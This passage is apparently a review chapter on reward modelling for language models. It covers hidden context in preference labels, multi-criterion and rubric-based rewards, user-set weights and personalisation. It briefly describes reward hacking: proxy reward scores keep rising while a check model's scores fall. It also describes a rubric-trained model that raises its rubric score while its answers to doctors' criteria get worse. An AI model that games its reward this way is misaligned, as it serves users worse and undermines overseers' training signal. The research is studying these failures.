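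Researchers call this *reward hacking*. In one experiment by Zhang and colleagues, scores from a reward model trained on overall labels kept rising during training, while scores from a more reliable reward model, which they used as a check, rose at first and then fell.

### Hidden context

The label also leaves out who gave it and which criterion they had in mind. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call such missing information *hidden context*. Suppose there are two groups of annotators who value responses A and B as follows:

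| | 60% of annotators | 40% of annotators | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response A | 1 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Response B | 0 | 5 | 2.0 |

If everyone answers without error, A wins 60% of comparisons. The reward model therefore gives A a reward higher than B's by log(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.41, although B's average utility is higher by 1.4, because comparisons don't record how strong each preference is. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method that uses only such comparisons can always rank options correctly by average utility. Ratings could give the correct ranking, because fitting them by least squares gives the average, but only if a rating of 5 means the same to everyone.

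Annotators' mistakes can help here. If each person answers according to the Bradley–Terry model, people in the majority mistakenly pick B 27% of the time and people in the minority mistakenly pick A less than 1% of the time, so B wins 56% of comparisons. The result depends on how people err, which designers rarely know.

With more than two responses, the learned rewards follow a voting rule called the *Borda count*. When the comparisons cover all pairs equally, the reward model ranks each response by its average win rate against the others. Suppose there is a third response, C, and the majority ranks the three A, B, C, while the minority ranks them B, C, A. A wins 60% of its comparisons, B wins 70% and C wins 20%, so B now comes first, although 60% of annotators still prefer A to B. The majority can put A back in first place by falsely claiming to prefer C to B, which lowers B's win rate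 to 40%.

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the learned order matches average utility if the hidden context adds independent random variation with the same distribution for every response. The example breaks this condition because opinions differ much more about B than about A.

They studied the problem on a public dataset in which annotators judged about half the pairs of responses by helpfulness and the rest by harmlessness. They trained reward models on each half and on both together, then tested them on pairs of responses to *jailbreaks*, which are prompts meant to trick a model into giving harmful answers. Each pair had one safe response and one harmful one.

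They also trained a model that predicts a range of utilities for each response instead of one number. A response that does well on one criterion and badly on the other gets a wide range. A cautious system can rank responses by the 1st percentile of their predicted utilities. If utilities follow a normal distribution, a refusal with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.5 scores −1.2, while a harmful answer with an average of 1 and a standard deviation of 2 scores −3.7.

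| Reward model | Labels used | Prefers the harmful response | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| One number | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| One number | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| One number | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Range, judged by its average | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Range, judged by its bottom 1% | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The cautious rule failed about half as often as the ordinary model trained on both sets of labels, but its accuracy was two points lower. It still failed more than three times as often as the model trained only on harmlessness labels. This dataset records which criterion each label refers to, so a designer could simply train two reward models and combine them.

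### A label for each criterion

Developers have done this for several years. Llama 2 Chat, an earlier model from Meta, used two reward models and balanced them during training, as *Optimizing Safe and Aligned Language Generation* (2025) recounts. The HelpSteer datasets then gave each response separate scores for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. A reward model R with k outputs learns such scores by minimising the squared error

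(R₁(x, y) − s₁)² + … + (R_k(x, y) − s_k)²

where s₁ to s_k are the annotators' scores. The designer then has to combine the outputs. *Multi-Head ProbeRM* (2026) takes the plain average of five scores, so anyone can see how much each contributed to the total. It contrasts this with ArmoRM, an earlier reward model with 19 criteria, in which a second network chooses the weights separately for each prompt.

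Weighting all criteria equally can be a poor choice. *Self-Evaluation Is Already There* (2026), which uses the five HelpSteer2 criteria, tells its judge that complexity and verbosity are descriptive and that higher scores on them are not always better. A plain average of the five scores rewards long, complicated answers to simple questions.

Zhang and colleagues compared overall labels with criterion scores, and also trained both kinds of output on one shared network. The table shows accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, for a small model with 2 billion parameters:

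| | 40,000 comparisons, 5 criteria | 400,000 comparisons, 4 criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Overall labels only | 64.2% | 68.2% |
| Criterion scores only | 55.8% | 50.6% |
| Both, using the overall output | 71.0% | 72.8% |
| Both, using the average of the criteria | 65.4% | 63.6% |

People scored 20,000 responses by criterion for the first column, and a GPT model scored 240,000 for the second. Alone, these scores did worse than overall labels, but adding them to overall labels raised accuracy by 6.8 points in the first column and 4.6 in the second. Some of this gain may come from the extra data rather than from separating the criteria, and the best competing method that used only overall labels was within 1.5 points of joint training in both columns. Joint training also helped against reward hacking, since the check scores kept rising throughout training.

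A larger version with five criteria, 20,000 scored responses and 80,000 comparisons reached 90.4%, the same as ArmoRM with 19 criteria and about 16 times as much data. The 14 extra criteria brought no visible advantage, but the two models differ in too many other ways to isolate the effect of those criteria.

Labelling every pair on every criterion makes the cost grow in proportion to k. Vu, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Objective-Conditioned Active Preference Learning for Multi-Objective Alignment*, therefore treat each combination of a pair and a criterion as a separate question. In each of six rounds, the language model produces 3,000 pairs of responses, which makes 15,000 possible questions for five criteria, and the method may ask 300 of them. It scores a question about criterion i by

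|q − pᵢ| × novelty

Here q is the probability that the language model currently gives to the first response being better, and pᵢ is the predicted probability that it is better on criterion i. Novelty measures how much the change to the model from a new label would differ from the changes produced by earlier labels for the same criterion. If q is 0.8 and pᵢ is 0.75 for helpfulness and 0.2 for harmlessness, a question about harmlessness is worth 12 times as much as one about helpfulness at equal novelty.

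Vu and colleagues tested this on datasets with two, four and five criteria, always with 1,800 labels in total. For the largest of their three models, the average reward with two criteria was 10.72, compared with 9.37 for random questions. With five criteria it was 69.55, compared with 69.46, a difference smaller than the variation between evaluation runs. The budget allowed 900 labels per criterion with two criteria but only 360 with five, which may explain part of the smaller gain over random questions. The datasets also differ in their prompts and reward scales, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of the number of criteria.

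Other researchers discard pairs on which the criteria disagree. Vu and colleagues found that this throws away useful information. It also becomes impractical as the number of criteria grows. If the criteria were independent, they would all agree on half of the pairs with two criteria, but on only 6% with five.

Criteria may also fail to capture what people care about. *Pragmatic Feature Preferences* (2024), an earlier proposal to have people compare options feature by feature, gives the example of someone who prefers a football to a basketball but has no opinion about bounciness, colour or size. This person could easily label which ball they prefer overall but would have to make up a preference for each feature.

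### Written rubrics

A *rubric* replaces general criteria with a checklist for one prompt, such as "tells the user to call an ambulance". A second language model, the judge, decides whether a response meets each item. The usual reward is

R = (w₁s₁ + … + w_m s_m) / (w₁ + … + w_m)

where m is the number of items, sᵢ is 1 if the response meets item i and 0 otherwise, and whoever writes the rubric sets the weights wᵢ. The author is often another language model. Training then compares several responses to the same prompt and makes those with above-average rewards more likely.

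Training on more rubric items can improve a model. In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), a model trained on full rubrics scored 37.2% on a set of medical questions, while one trained only on the essential items scored 34.9%. The items' weights made little difference. This can happen when scores on the items tend to rise and fall together, because almost any weights will then rank the responses in the same order. But in *MetaRubric* (2026), adjusting both the wording and the weights during training raised scores by 3.2 points on a harder set of medical questions and 4.4 points on a dental set.

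*Autorubric* (2026) trained a model on instructions with an average of 7.4 items each. The number of test responses that met every item rose from 21 to 30 out of 81, and responses became a third shorter. Responses improved most on items about style, phrasing and format, but still did not meet some items about content and facts.

A weighted sum encourages this pattern because it gives the same reward for an easy item as for a hard one of equal weight. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), for example, a small model trained on medical rubrics raised its rubric score from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on criteria that doctors had written and the training had not used fell from 54.1 to 26.0. When told "My baby has a fever", the model wrote almost 11,000 characters and failed both of the doctors' criteria, one of which required it not to bury the referral to a doctor in a long text.

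Length was not the main cause, since cutting responses by 42% left the doctors' score unchanged. What helped was to group the items and give credit only for complete groups. Suppose ten items of equal weight fall into groups of four, three and three, and the call for an ambulance belongs to the group of four:

| Response | Weighted sum | Complete groups only |
|---|---|---|
| Meets everything except the ambulance item | 0.9 | 0.6 |
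| Meets the ambulance group and one other group, nothing else | 0.7 | 0.7 |

Grouping reverses the ranking of the two responses and changes how much reward a model gains by improving on a single item. If the model meets each of the four items in a group half the time, improving on one adds only an eighth as much reward as it would if the model always met the other three.

Grouping the original items without rewording them recovered a third of the loss on the doctors' criteria. Having the judge read the whole list and give one overall score recovered nearly 40%, so an overall judgement made with the criteria in view did better than adding up separate verdicts. The full method also rewrites each group and adds a condition, such as delaying urgent care, that cancels the group's credit. It scored 35.0 on the rubric and 36.8 on the doctors' criteria. Both scores are better than the weighted sum's,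 but the score on the doctors' criteria is still far below the untrained model's 54.1.

Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, borrow a different formula from school testing. They suppose that each response has a hidden quality z, and that the chance of meeting item i is

Φ(aᵢ(z − bᵢ))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, bᵢ is the item's difficulty, and aᵢ measures how sharply the item separates good responses from bad ones. A network predicts both numbers from the text of the item. The reward is the value of z that best explains all the verdicts, after allowing for how common each quality is.

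Averaged over four datasets, a model trained with this reward met 1.7 percentage points more of the criteria than one trained on the weighted sum. The formula also shows which items would be most informative to check next. Checking only half the items lowered performance by at most 0.1 points compared with checking all of them under the weighted sum. This saves many verdicts, since checking every item takes 2,560 verdicts per step when training on 32 prompts with eight responses each and ten items per rubric.

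The method infers the importance of each item, so nobody has to choose weights. But it assumes that all items measure one underlying quality, so it cannot represent conflicts between them. For example, if safer responses tend to be less helpful, no single z can describe both safety and helpfulness.

### How many criteria are really different

Separate labels are useful only if annotators can judge the criteria separately and agree on them. In *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026), 23,404 people in Britain and the United States talked to two models at once and compared them overall and on four criteria. They rated the models as tied 10% of the time overall but 65% of the time on trust, ethics and safety. Participants chose their own topics, so many conversations probably contained nothing unsafe to compare. A developer who wants safety labels has to choose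 prompts that raise safety issues.

Agreement can vary widely even within one questionnaire. In *Rating the Raters* (2026), people judged comments on ten items related to hate speech. Their agreement ranged from 0.54 for status to 0.81 for respect, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. In *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery* (2026), people agreed most about whether an answer was complete and least about whether it kept to its scope. In *Balancing Usefulness and Naturalness* (2026), a model's judgements of code-review comments agreed with people's at 0.85 for relevance but only 0.64 for clarity.

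These differences affect the number of labels needed. By the earlier rule, an error rate of p multiplies the information in each answer by (1−2p)², so a criterion with 30% wrong answers needs roughly four times as many labels as one with 10%. Asking the same number of questions about every criterion therefore wastes effort on clear criteria and leaves vague ones poorly measured.

Correlated criteria have the opposite effect and reduce the amount there is to learn. Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, took eleven concepts, including helpfulness, fluency and safety, and represented each as a direction in the internal numbers of a reward model. They then calculated the *effective rank* of the set:

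exp(−Σ pᵢ log pᵢ)

where pᵢ is the share of the total variation that lies along the i-th independent direction, as measured by its singular value. Eleven equally strong and unrelated directions would score 11, while two with shares of 0.9 and 0.1 score about 1.4. The eleven concepts scored 3.48. Five of them, all to do with quality, scored just 1.54 together.

Eleven independent weights require 40 error-free answers by the earlier count, while three and a half require about 10. This saving is real only if the overlap comes from the responses and not from how it was measured. Eldagla and colleagues derived each concept's direction from texts that a language model wrote to show a lot or a little of it. When they repeated this for six concepts using texts from a different model, the new directions only partly matched the old ones, with an average similarity of 0.67 on a scale from −1 to 1. For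 the concept of repetition, the two directions pointed in opposite ways.

Written rubrics overlap too. *ARCO* (2026), which trains agents that work in several steps, varied the number of rubric items per step from 1 to 9. Nine items still covered only about three themes, mostly because they repeated the same point in different words. By contrast, in *Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026), a judge's accuracy rose steadily as the rubric grew from 1 item to 20, although going from 1 to 5 added only 0.4 points, reaching 70.2%. The paper takes the rise as a sign that each item adds something new, but repeated items could also raise accuracy by averaging out the judge's mistakes.

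Overlap between rubric items also shifts the weights. If one item asks for accuracy and another for accurate dates, a wrong date loses points twice, much as splitting an objective in a survey gives it more weight. The guides to writing rubrics in *Chasing the Tail* (2025) and *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) therefore advise avoiding or removing such duplicates.

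Some of the correlation comes from the judge, because people and models who like a text overall tend to score it higher on everything. Psychologists call this the *halo effect*. *Towards Self-Referential Analytic Assessment* (2026) asked language models to score essays by language learners. GPT-4.1's overall scores correlated more strongly with the reference scores for complexity (0.93) than its own complexity scores did (0.85). Such a judge may be giving its general impression of a text whichever criterion it is asked to score.

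*Inter-dimension Dependence for Multi-Dimensional Evaluation of Open-Ended Text* (2026) proposes testing for this by comparing a judge's accuracy on texts that deserve similar scores on all criteria with its accuracy on texts that deserve very different ones. A judge that can't separate the criteria does much worse on the second kind. The halo effect is difficult to measure, though. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), the measured effect for the same human raters was between 0 and 0.26 in one analysis and between 0.36 and 0.59 in another, so figures from different experiments are not comparable.

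Scores on different criteria aren't always strongly correlated. In *Loop-Back Authority in LLM Agent Teams* (2026), five language models scored texts on six criteria, with a separate prompt for each. The correlations between criteria ranged from −0.16 to 0.21. Separate prompts may prevent the halo effect, but a lot of random error in the scores would also produce low correlations.

### Weights that the user sets at run time

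A developer can let each user choose the weights after training. The language model then receives them along with the prompt, like the weight-conditioned policies for robots. Training maximises the weighted sum of the k expected rewards for many weight vectors, usually with the same penalty for moving away from the starting model. *One Model for All* (2026) uses one training run for all users, who might want more helpfulness, more brevity, or more creativity with somewhat less caution.

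Earlier methods avoided training on many weights at once. As *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) explains, the simplest trains a separate model for every weight vector, which is impractical with many criteria. *Rewarded soups* (2023) trains only one model per criterion and averages the models' parameters using the user's weights. MOD (2024) also trains one model per criterion but averages the models' probabilities for the next piece of text.

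Such mixtures can produce broken text. *ParetoHqD* (2025) compared several methods on an assistant with two criteria and found that all but two produced collapsed language in more than 30% of responses. It attributes the collapse to weighted sums, which it says teach the model conflicting patterns. Its own method, which trains on selected high-quality data, largely avoided the problem and also worked with three criteria.

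Users can also write their weights into the prompt, which requires no training. *MATO* (2026) found that this gave good responses that didn't follow the weights closely, while trained methods followed the weights smoothly but gave worse responses overall. Its own method models each criterion separately and mixes the results as the model writes the response. This achieved better trade-offs than the other methods that need no training.

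Steerable models improve on one overall label by giving users control over the weights, but a user who sets them badly will get worse responses than the default. *ParetoHqD* tests two or three criteria. Users who had to set ten weights by hand would face all the problems people have when stating weights for routes.

### Personal weights from a few comparisons

A system can instead infer the weights from a user's choices. Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, assume that everyone's reward is a different mixture of the same few components:

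r_u(x, y) = λ_u1 φ₁(x, y) + … + λ_uJ φ_J(x, y)

All users share the functions φ, but each user u has their own weights λ. Suppose one component measures formality, and one of two otherwise identical responses is one point more formal. A user with a weight of 2 picks the more formal response 88% of the time, and a user with a weight of −2 picks it 12% of the time. A single reward trained on both users' answers would score the two responses equally and suit neither user.

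The procedure has three steps:

1. Collect comparisons from many users and fit the components and everyone's weights together, by maximising the Bradley–Terry probability of the answers.
2. For a new user, keep the components fixed and ask for 10 to 20 comparisons. Each question pairs two responses that differ in the direction where the user's weights are most uncertain.
3. Estimate the new user's weights and produce responses with a high personal reward.

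Nobody names the criteria or sets the weights. In a test with simulated judges, choosing the questions this way took 15 answers to reach an accuracy that took more than 40 with random questions. With a fixed 40 answers per user, using more than six components brought little further improvement, because each extra component adds a weight to estimate.

Shenfeld and colleagues then recruited 28 volunteers, learned each person's weights from 15 comparisons and tested them on 15 more. The volunteers preferred the personalised response to GPT-4o's default 67% of the time, with a margin of error of about ten points. The test didn't include responses tailored to a different volunteer, so it doesn't show that the personal weights were the reason for this preference. Some of the gain could come from changes that nearly everyone likes.

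Eldagla and colleagues made this comparison on two large collections of real people's choices, *PRISM* and *Community Alignment*. They split each user's weights into a shared part and a personal part. On *Community Alignment*, the model's accuracy on new choices was 3 percentage points higher than the original reward model's. Removing the personal part changed accuracy by less than a tenth of a point, well within the margin of error. For new users, personal weights learned from five answers lowered accuracy by 1.2 points.

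Too little data is unlikely to be the whole explanation, since the typical user in *Community Alignment* had made 225 comparisons and restricting the test to the most active users did not change the result. The method can also find strong personal tastes. For 60 artificial users with clearly different preferences, a user's own weights predicted 91% of choices, while shared weights predicted 52%. Real people may differ in ways that this reward model's internal numbers don't capture, or they may differ less than the artificial users did.

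Eldagla and colleagues also found an error in the published code for *LoRe* (2025), a similar method with higher reported accuracy. The code formatted rejected responses as lists, with brackets and quotation marks, so a model could recognise them by their punctuation. Once they corrected this, accuracy fell from about 98% to 59%.

Preferences differ between groups of people. Petrova and colleagues found that a model's rank among 28 models changed by an average of 2.8 places between age groups, about twice as much as between ethnic or political groups. But a difference between group averages can be clear in thousands of answers and still be little help in predicting one person's next choice.

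### Who chooses the weights

The main objection to using separate criteria is that it only postpones the decision about how to trade them off, such as how much politeness to give up for more accuracy. A developer who picks the weights by trial and error has the same problem that the designers of self-driving cars had. Weighting the criteria equally is also a choice, and its effect depends on how the criteria are scaled and how many there are.

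One reply is to learn the weights from overall labels, as ArmoRM and the larger models by Zhang and colleagues do, so that people never have to state them. But the hidden-context problem arose with overall labels. In the example with A and B, weights fitted to the comparisons would favour A again, because the labels still don't record that the minority cares five times as much. Separate scores do make the result easier to inspect, and a developer who finds that length has a large weight can change that weight.

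*MPO* (2025) avoids fixed weights by maximising performance on whichever criterion is doing worst. It combines models trained separately to be helpful, harmless and humorous, and its lowest win rate across the three was higher than that of any competing method. This rule protects minorities better than a majority vote, but one criterion that is hard to satisfy, such as humour, can determine the result.

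Another reply is that the user should decide by answering the system's questions. *Comparison-based Active Preference Learning for Multi-dimensional Personalization* picks comparisons that each rule out about half of the plausible weights. In *Inference-Time Personalized Alignment with a Few User Preference Queries*, Pădurean, Kamalaruban and colleagues (2025) do not aim to learn the weights. Their system generates a fixed pool of responses and asks for comparisons until it has found the user's favourite. It treats every answer as correct, which makes the search fast but gives it little protection against a careless click. Both methods make more sense for someone who will use a system for months than for someone with a single question about ibuprofen.

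Language models can also judge responses in the person's place. *Rethinking Personalized Generation* (2026) builds a ranking of responses from a profile of the user, such as their past reviews, without asking for any comparisons. Its method scored only about 0.005 below the best reward model fitted to each user's own labelled choices, on a measure of word overlap with a reference text. However, word overlap is a weak sign of satisfaction, and a profile can't show how a user would settle a conflict between criteria that they have never written about.

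Models can replace annotators and still reproduce average human judgements well. In *Rating the Raters*, comment scores from people and from models had a rank correlation of 0.92. But the labels can depend heavily on which model is used. In *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs Do Not Guarantee* (2025), three models labelled the same medical answers with identical instructions, and their average agreement was only 0.12, where 0 is chance.

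Using labels from models can also hide disagreement between people. On nine of the ten items in *Rating the Raters*, the models agreed with each other more than people did. On the direct question about hate speech, agreement was 0.86 among models and 0.66 among people. A developer who relies on model labels gets more consistent data but loses evidence that annotators weigh the criteria differently.
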